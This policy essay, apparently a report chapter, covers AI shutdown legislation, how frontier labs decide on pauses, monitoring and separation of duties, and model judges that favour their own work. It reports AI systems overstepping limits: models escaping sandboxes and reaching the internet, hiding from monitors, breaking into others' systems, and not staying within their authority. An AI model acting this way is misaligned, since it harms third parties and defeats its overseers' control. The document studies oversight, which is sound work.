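The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he will be better placed to promote a new version, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will hold the majority from January. Passing the House wouldn't be enough, however, because President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

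Several related proposals would regulate development or set standards, instead of giving officials a direct power over running systems.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July 2026; a sponsor outlined changes in November |
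| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to find, monitor and control agents | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new department sets safety rules | Unveiled in September 2026 |
| California executive order | Speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026 |

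The Stop Rogue AI Act is the most relevant to ordinary companies. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), its guidelines would cover how an organisation tracks its agents, verifies who built them, monitors them and decides which uses to accept. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) adds that the standards would also cover shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. The refund company needs such guidance more than it needs the government to have an emergency power over the largest models, because it will probably have to stop its own agent long before a government gets involved.

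The Sanders and Casar bill goes furthest. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that some violations would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, including its training and any derivatives under their control. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Perez describes the AI Kill Switch Act as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation.

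### Should governments have this power?

The main argument for letting a government order a stop is that the company running a model may have good reasons to wait. The earlier threshold for stopping the refund agent, *C* / (*C* + *L*), works if one party bears both the cost of a needless stop (*C*) and the loss that a stop would prevent (*L*). A developer bears much of the cost of withdrawing its model, but strangers may bear most of the harm if the model stays in use.

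Suppose a faulty model could cause $1 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $100 million. Withdrawing a model needlessly would cost the developer $50 million and its customers another $200 million.

| Whose costs count | Cost of a needless stop | Loss prevented | Stop when the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's only | $50 million | $100 million | 33% |
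| Everyone's | $250 million | $1 billion | 20% |
| Everyone's, but ignoring customers' losses from the stop | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |

If the chance of a fault is 25%, the developer does best by carrying on, although society as a whole would be better off if the developer stopped. A public authority could order the stop. But it could also order a stop when carrying on would be better for society, as the last row shows. Officials may act when they think the chance of a fault is only 5%, if the public would blame them for a disaster but not for disrupting thousands of businesses.

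A stop could cause businesses large losses. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the question of business continuity, and a critic quoted in Computer Weekly warns that a false alarm could shut down something critical. For example, stopping a model that a hospital relies on to sort urgent messages might do more harm than the fault that prompted the stop.

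A stop doesn't have to be total. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider slowing the service, disabling a single ability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. These options are sensible, but the bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure only when writing the rules, not when issuing an emergency order, when the requirement would matter most. Companies also need backups. If the refund agent had run on Fable 5, it would have lost its model for 19 days with almost no notice, and the support manager would have needed another tested model or enough staff to issue the refunds by hand.

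Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues against the power itself in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse it or create unforeseen problems than to stop an emergency with it. A government could use the power to threaten a company that has criticised it, or to favour a competitor. This worry is more credible because the June directive was secret, and outsiders could not check whether the danger was real.

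But the government can stop a model even without a stop law, as it did in June using export controls. Anthropic received no clear statement of the evidence, and the use of export controls led to a broader stop than the directive itself required. So the practical choice is between a power with rules and an improvised one. A statute could reduce the scope for abuse if it requires written reasons, prompt review and a short expiry date. Perez proposes all three, along with stated conditions for resuming service and a named party to certify that the company has met them. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for review and a report to Congress. Without an expiry date, though, a weakly justified order could last for months while the company waits for a court.

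Officials may also lack the evidence to decide well. The developer usually knows its model best, and it designs many of the tests. The critic in Computer Weekly calls detection "the real bottleneck", since nobody can stop an agent they haven't noticed. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because for the first four days an official wouldn't have known where to send an order. The bill allows a report to arrive up to 15 days later, and a report that late might help prevent a second incident but would do little about the first.

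The best answer is to give officials better access to evidence before they need it. Perez proposes giving authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to examine developers' findings, and points to recent protections for employees who report serious dangers. The 24-hour reports in California and New York would also be much more useful if they went to an office with technical staff and the authority to act. Officials would still know less than the developer, but they would only need to know enough to justify a short pause while they find out more.

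Another objection, from Thierer, is that a legal minimum could create a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to exceed it. That is a real risk when companies can satisfy a rule with paperwork. The objection is weaker against a requirement that companies be able to shut a system down, because an inspector can test that directly, and a company that passes still has good reason to build a faster or more precise control. Supporters of the bill argue that reliable controls would help developers sell agents to cautious customers.

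The same critic also expects attackers to target shutdown controls by trying to steal them, fake an order or hold the controls for ransom. Perez proposes checking the sender's identity and authority, as the refund company would for its own agent. The bill leaves the controls with each company, so attackers would have no single national switch to steal, but a convincing forged order could still shut down a model that thousands of businesses use. The developer needs a quick way to confirm an order with the department, using contact details it had before the order arrived.

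An American order couldn't stop criminals from running copies of an openly available model on their own computers, or undo what an agent has already done, so the government shouldn't rely only on the power to order a stop. These limits don't justify leaving it without that power over the largest commercial models, since a few companies run those models and could stop them within minutes.

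## Who decides inside an AI laboratory?

A government that orders a company to stop a model depends on someone at the company to carry out the order. Usually there is no order, and the company decides for itself. An AI laboratory is a company that develops the most advanced models. Before the refund agent could use its model, people at one of these laboratories decided to train the model, to let their own staff work with it, and to release it. They could have paused at any of these stages.

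After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and observed that new laws increasingly treat such frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. A framework can serve that purpose only if it makes clear who takes each decision. OpenAI's framework covers this in about one of its 21 pages.

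### Recommending, deciding and overruling

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, such as the death of thousands of people. A Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

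Before a release, staff report on what the model can do and on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designated deputy makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

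The advisory group is less independent than this sequence suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for limited terms and can decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". This makes sense because a committee that could block decisions by failing to meet might delay an urgent stop. But the same rule lets the chief executive release a model without the group's advice. OpenAI could require that advice before a release and still let its leaders stop work without consulting the group.

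The board committee has more power. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) gives it authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit that oversees the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models too, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring.

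The advocacy group found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff for this work. Without them, by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, the committee will tend to accept what management proposes. Its requests for data are a sensible response, since it can refuse to decide until it knows more, but they don't help if nobody tells the committee there is a decision to make.

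Anthropic gives two people the role that OpenAI gives to one. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a responsible scaling officer, who looked after the policy and received anonymous reports of breaches from staff. Under that version, the chief executive and this officer jointly decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether to deploy it. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

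Anthropic designed the Trust to be independent of its investors, so the trustees have no financial stake in the company. They were to gain the power to elect a majority of the board, which gives them influence over who runs Anthropic, but the earlier policy didn't let them veto a particular model. In an online discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, one commenter argued that the board could lawfully dismiss the chief executive in the public interest even at great cost to shareholders, but doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. This is only one person's opinion, but replacing directors is certainly a slow way to stop an imminent release.

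Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific. Its February 2025 version requires an "appropriate corporate governance body" to find a safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The framework gives three councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous ability, but does not specify which makes the final decision. A September 2025 update extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

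| Release of a risky model | OpenAI | Anthropic (before version 3.0) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the model | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | A corporate governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board, which has a safety committee | The board | Not specified |

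Starting a training run gets less attention than releasing a model. OpenAI's framework applies during development only if forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before its release. Otherwise, the framework doesn't require anyone's approval to start training. This is reasonable for small experiments, but a laboratory can't always predict what a large run will produce.

### Letting a model work inside the company

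A model can do damage before its release because staff give it access to code and internal systems. OpenAI's framework covers an agent for internal use if it substantially advances what such systems can do. Before large-scale internal use, a model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own harmful actions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such decision. Some staff had access to a model trained for long tasks, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who checks what happened and may resume the work if the alarm was false. The user probably understands the task best but also wants it finished, so this arrangement lacks separation of duties.

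OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a stricter rule for the company's research systems. If the monitor finds a likely violation of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the teams disagree about whether it is false, they should pause the activity.

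The new rule makes doubt a reason to stop, which reverses an earlier choice. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The evaluation later led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

The control itself is also faster. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a "Control Room" that can halt further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own stop control. Most of the delay now comes from the human response. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a problem, and the teams then have another 30 minutes, so an agent could continue for about an hour before anyone has to stop it.

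### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic (2026) dates its first Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models' abilities became more dangerous. The company acknowledged that the policy implicitly required a temporary pause in training if the safeguards fell behind those abilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published plans for improving safety and on regular Risk Reports.

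GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that a Risk Report assesses both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's own model adds to what other companies already create. The report also gives the company's reasons for continuing. Anthropic can therefore report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and still continue. If the decision to continue rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

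Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* in February 2026 that no one would benefit if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. A careful company that pauses may lose customers, researchers and influence to less careful ones. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, replied in the same article that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

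An invented example shows why neither argument is decisive. If each of five laboratories adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, a laboratory that pauses alone lowers the chance only from 5% to 4%, and perhaps by less if its customers move to a competitor. Each can reasonably conclude that pausing alone achieves little, but if all five reason this way, the chance stays at 5%, even if they would all prefer to stop together. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason to want common rules, but every laboratory can also use it to justify continuing until those rules exist.

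Requiring the Trust's approval improves on a policy that only required the company to inform it, because a company can easily compare itself with competitors in its own favour, while the trustees gain nothing financially from a release. But this protection depends on who determines whether a decision rests partly on marginal risk. If management can present the overall risk as acceptable, the special approval doesn't apply.

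OpenAI may likewise relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This last condition limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, but several companies could still weaken theirs in response to one another.

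### The pauses of 2026

The pledges were a poor guide to which company would pause. In August, OpenAI slowed the training of its latest models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days earlier, Anthropic had said its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic nevertheless halted some work that summer.

| What stopped | Trigger | How it ended |
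|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face intrusion and signs that the Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
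| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authority | OpenAI was still citing it as a held-back model on 18 November |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Announced in August, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems | The training environments were paused for several weeks |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's August post attributes the slowdown to the intrusion and the early evidence about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so it is hard to tell how much each trigger mattered.

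OpenAI didn't disclose who decided on the pause. The August post uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the person or body that ordered or ended the pause. Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended it publicly, and the framework gives him or his designee the final decision. He is therefore the most likely decision-maker, but this doesn't show who first asked for the pause, whether anyone objected, or whether the board committee took part.

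OpenAI planned to keep the largest run paused while it did smaller training runs, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The post didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later. Four days after that, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached that level. The company was therefore devising safeguards as it needed them. OpenAI could reply that the framework requires it only to specify adequate safeguards before continuing, and that it had described isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring. Even on that reading, OpenAI wrote the standard, judged that its own safeguards met it, and gained from resuming.

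The September pause had a clearer trigger, a research model in training that exploited a network configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming.

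This was stronger evidence for a restart than an assurance that the company had fixed the original error. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but harder routes may still exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that outside reviewers had separately found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the repairs. Both news reports attribute the restart to OpenAI without naming anyone who approved it. The company announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

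Less is publicly known about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release after the internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI hasn't publicly said who made that decision. The chief executive could have made it, or the board committee could have made another formal request, and each would suggest something very different about how well the committee works.

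Anthropic described its own halts on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. They were narrower than OpenAI's, covering external cyber evaluations and the riskier environments in which its models trained. More recently it delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Anthropic could therefore still slow down after dropping its pledge in February, but at times of its own choosing.

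A laboratory can end its own pause, unlike the operator of a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging that the company has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". No court has tested that claim yet. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against it because they delayed valuable work, though they came after serious failures.

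### What OpenAI changed in its rules

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company has changed its practice more than its formal rules. The published text dated from April 2025, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have replaced it by the end of November.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a laboratory should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The company was still developing a framework to require this. Its November post describes one safety review between research and use by OpenAI's staff, and another between staff use and release. These reviews partly fill a gap in the old framework, which concentrated on release.

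The November post is vaguer about authority. Under it, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Under the April 2025 framework, reviewing every covered deployment is part of the group's job. If the new reviews can go ahead without the group, a model could move from research into daily use by staff without anyone outside the project examining it. The old framework still applies to some of these decisions, so OpenAI should clarify when the group's review is compulsory.

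The advisory group also needs people to prepare the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It requires the company to document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations. Breaking this framework can lead to penalties under California law, but Not For Private Gain points out that it omits the promise to stop development at the Critical threshold. That promise, the most important one for a pause, is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach but which is harder to enforce.

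OpenAI now wants common standards. It said publicly that its pause had been costly and that it didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable rules. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each limit. They made the proposal hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws on the pace of development.

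Common limits would address the problem of five laboratories that each hesitate to pause alone, but OpenAI left open who would enforce them. It suggested using perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, as the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A laboratory could therefore end up deciding for itself whether it had reached a limit.

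### When Claude leads the research

AI systems do a growing share of the research behind decisions to train, release or pause a model. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when it reaches a level called AL4, at which Claude leads under human supervision.

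Claude can lead an experiment by planning the steps, writing the code and interpreting the results, while a person chooses the question and decides whether to accept the answer. The index's 26% figure is therefore not the share of Anthropic's decisions that Claude makes. Supervision should also include the authority to stop the work. Under Anthropic's policy, people decide whether to deploy a model or accept its risks.

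Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the models may share a bias about what counts as leading. The result also depends on how the company divides its work into pieces. The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is still striking, although the share can't grow by the same factor in the next six months because it would pass 100%. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes concern that laboratories are approaching the point where AI builds more powerful AI by itself.

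The share of work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up research. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the rest took as long as before, and the steps had to follow one another, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To make it five times as fast, Claude would have to do 80% of the work instantly. AI also speeds up work that people lead, so the effect could be larger.

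The same month, OpenAI similarly reported in "Research acceleration" that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. People at OpenAI therefore still did more than choose the topic, at least for longer tasks.

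The two companies' statements are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. People can set every priority while Claude leads a quarter of the work that follows. How much authority people keep depends on how closely they examine that work, which neither company's figures measure. As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic's supervisors independently examined only one in five of the pieces that Claude leads, Claude would in effect decide the other four, or about 21% of all the company's research and development.

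Supervisors may come to depend on AI for their evidence too. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its monitoring already sends suspicious activity to automated investigators before a person sees it. A research director who chooses next month's experiments from a list that a model has written and ranked sets the priorities only in the sense that the finance controller approves refunds she hasn't examined.

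## What if the approver has an interest in the answer?

When OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026, the company judged its own safeguards and gained from the restart. This is a conflict of interest, which exists when someone who decides on behalf of others has a separate stake in the outcome. The decision can still be sound, but outsiders can't easily distinguish a sound decision from a convenient one, and the person deciding may not be able to either.

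| Who approves | What favours a yes |
|---|---|
| The person who asked for the work | He wants it finished, and he shares any misunderstanding in his own instructions |
| Someone whose pay depends on speed | Every careful check costs them money |
| A model that judges its own output, or a copy's | It may score familiar work too highly and repeat the same mistakes |
| A vendor that could stop an agent it earns from | Stopping the agent cuts its revenue |
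| A laboratory that rules on its own model | Delay costs it customers and its lead over competitors |

A model has no financial stake in the answer, so "interest" applies only loosely to the third case, but its tendency to overrate its own work causes the same harm.

Paying an approver for speed can distort his decisions even if he is honest. Suppose the refund company pays the support manager €1 for each refund he approves without a further check, and he expects to lose €5 of his bonus if a refund turns out to be wrong. He earns more by skipping the check whenever the chance of an error is below 20%. The company loses €40 on a wrong refund and €2 when it delays a correct one, so it wants a check whenever the chance of an error is above about 5%. Refunds with a chance of error between about 5% and 20% go out unchecked because of how the company pays him.

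An approver's interest can also favour refusal. The finance controller looks better when less money leaves the company, so she has some reason to refuse refunds that customers deserve. Her interest usefully opposes the manager's, but neither of them represents the customer, so someone should check a sample of the refunds she refuses as well as the ones she approves.

### Separation of duties

The usual remedy comes from bookkeeping, where businesses give the steps of a transaction to different people. An employee who can order goods, confirm their arrival and pay the invoice can invent a supplier and pay herself. If different people handle these steps, at least two of them have to cooperate to commit the fraud. The separation also catches honest mistakes, because the second person doesn't start with the first person's assumptions. In 1987 the computer scientists David Clark and David Wilson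 argued that commercial computer systems should enforce it.

An agent can make it look as if a company has separated these duties when it hasn't. Suppose the support manager starts the refund agent and also approves its refunds. The log shows a request from the agent and an approval from a human, but both depend on what the manager believes.

Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 refunds and 20 are wrong. Twelve are wrong because the manager gave the agent the wrong start date for the pricing error, and eight are the agent's mistakes. If the manager recognises three in four of the agent's mistakes, he catches six. He catches none of the other 12, because they match what he asked for. A second person who checks the refunds against the customers' contracts and recognises three in four of all the errors would catch 15 of the 20.

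GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, has a rule for this situation. Its coding agent, Copilot, can write a change and open a pull request. The fuller version of GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the change can still approve it, but their approval doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve it. Without this rule, any programmer could get around a review requirement by asking Copilot to write the change and then approving it as if it were a colleague's.

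The rule has no effect in projects that don't require approvals. Since 1 September, administrators have also been able to let Copilot's review feature give approvals that count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new change to the pull request cancels the approval.

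An administrator who turns this on should check whether Copilot can supply the missing approval for a change that Copilot wrote. If it can, one person could again put a change through without a colleague looking at it. Who controls the setting also matters, because GitHub lets a company either turn the feature off everywhere or leave the choice to each project's administrators, who may be the most eager to merge their work.

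The refund company has a milder version of this problem, because the support manager both sets the task and accepts the finished work, and nobody independent looks at the small refunds. The company could easily improve this by having someone in finance choose the sample and check it against the contracts before the manager accepts the work.

### Do models favour their own work?

Many companies have one model check another's output, as Anthropic does in auto mode. If the two are the same model or closely related, the reviewer might be too lenient. Researchers have found this hard to measure, since a model may rate its own answers higher simply because they are better.

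*Beyond the Surface* (2025) estimates a model's bias in scoring its own answers by comparing the model's scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' true quality. If the model's scores average 8 out of 10 and the gold judgments average 7, the estimated bias is one point.

A model that answered a hard question wrongly may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may vote for its own wrong answer by mistake rather than out of self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a model votes for its own wrong answers than for those of an equally capable model. If the rates were 60% and 57%, for example, only three percentage points would count as self-preference.

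Some bias seems to survive this kind of correction. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that graded the work of twelve models against lists of criteria. It reports a ratio that would be 1 if a judge treated its own work and other models' work equally. Among the outputs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems, so a preference for predictable text doesn't seem to explain all of the bias there. On medical conversations, the ratio for such outputs was only 1.03. When judges identified a programming answer as their own, the ratio rose to 1.88.

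*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a different result by having models judge selections instead of written text, which removes clues from writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small bias against their own selections remained after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness. When the researchers labelled selections of equal quality, judges raised their scores for those labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

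These results are compatible if much of the bias depends on the judge recognising its own work, or believing that it has. Removing labels is therefore easy and worthwhile, but it may not be enough for code or long explanations, where the style can reveal the author. Bias also seems to vary a lot with the task, so the refund company can't tell from these figures how lenient its reviewing model would be.

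### An agent with an agent for a boss

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic had an AI agent named Claudius run a small shop. Claudius worked alone in the first phase, and it gave away too many items and handed out discounts indiscriminately. For the second phase, Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and Claudius needed its approval for all financial decisions.

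Claudius often asked for permission to treat customers leniently. Seymour refused more than 100 of these requests but granted about eight times as many, an approval rate of about 89%. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled. A refund can cost a shop more than a discount does, so the shop may have lost through refunds some of the money it saved on discounts and giveaways.

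The approval rate alone doesn't show that Seymour was too lenient, because some of the requests may have been reasonable. People approve an even larger share of the permission prompts in Claude Code. The fall in discounts is hard to credit to Seymour alone, since The Decoder describes a revised structure in which Seymour also managed a second agent, Clothius. Still, the experiment gives little reason to believe that putting one agent in charge of another creates a firm check. Seymour had the formal authority to refuse every request, but Claudius decided which requests to make and how to describe them.

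### Is another developer's model independent?

A company could instead choose a reviewer model from a different developer. This prevents a model from judging its own work, and the second developer earns nothing from the first one's agent. But the two models may have learned from much of the same text and may make similar mistakes.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests whether AI judges favour other models by the same developer. Judges never score their own outputs, and the comparison covers every combination of judge and author. The paper cites earlier work which found that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves. If that is right, the fact that a judge comes from a different developer is weak evidence that it is independent.

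The refund company should care most about whether the two models miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 20% of wrong refunds. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of wrong refunds get past both, but if the second model misses half of the ones the first misses, 10% do. Planted refunds, like the ones that test the finance controller, would show how many errors both models miss. Giving the reviewer different evidence, such as the customers' contracts, may help more than using a model from a different developer.

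### Whose agent is it?

Like the approval, the agent's recommendations can be affected by a conflict of interest. This can happen if the company that supplies the agent earns more from some answers than from others.

The law of agency addresses conflicts of interest through the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. Under the Restatement, an agent may not secretly take a payment from the other side of a deal. The principal can agree to such payments for a single deal or a specified type of ordinary deal, but only after the agent has disclosed the important facts.

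Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent for the best headphones under €120. The company that supplies the agent earns a €9 commission on a €110 pair and nothing on an equally good pair at €95. A person buying on her behalf who took that commission without telling her would breach the duty of loyalty. An AI agent could recommend the more expensive pair just because the supplier tuned its rankings on revenue, even if no one told it to mislead her.

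The supplier would have to owe her this duty, since software can't. How far current law would impose it is unsettled. A sensible version would require the agent to show the commission next to the recommendation before she chooses. She wouldn't learn from a sentence about "payments from partners" in the terms of service that the recommended option costs €15 more than it needs to.

A supplier also has legitimate reasons to refuse some of what a user wants. It may refuse to help her defraud the shop, and a human agent's duty of loyalty never required such help either. The supplier's duty could therefore be fairly narrow. It could forbid hidden payments that affect the result but let the supplier set limits it states openly.

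The refund company can apply the same idea through its contract. If the vendor charges €1 for every refund the agent issues, it earns more when the agent is too generous and loses money whenever it stops the agent. A fee for each case the agent examines, whatever the result, would remove the gain from excess refunds. A fixed monthly fee would also remove most of the loss from stopping the agent.

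### Outside checks on laboratories

A laboratory decides when to release its own model, so separation of duties would mean giving someone else part of that decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

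Anthropic started with METR, which in May had published an outside review of Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated research (METR, 2026). METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix explaining what differed. This is a good sign, because readers could see the report changing under review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's new access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their findings but can't veto them, and METR may publicly criticise the redactions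 without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see this team's work.

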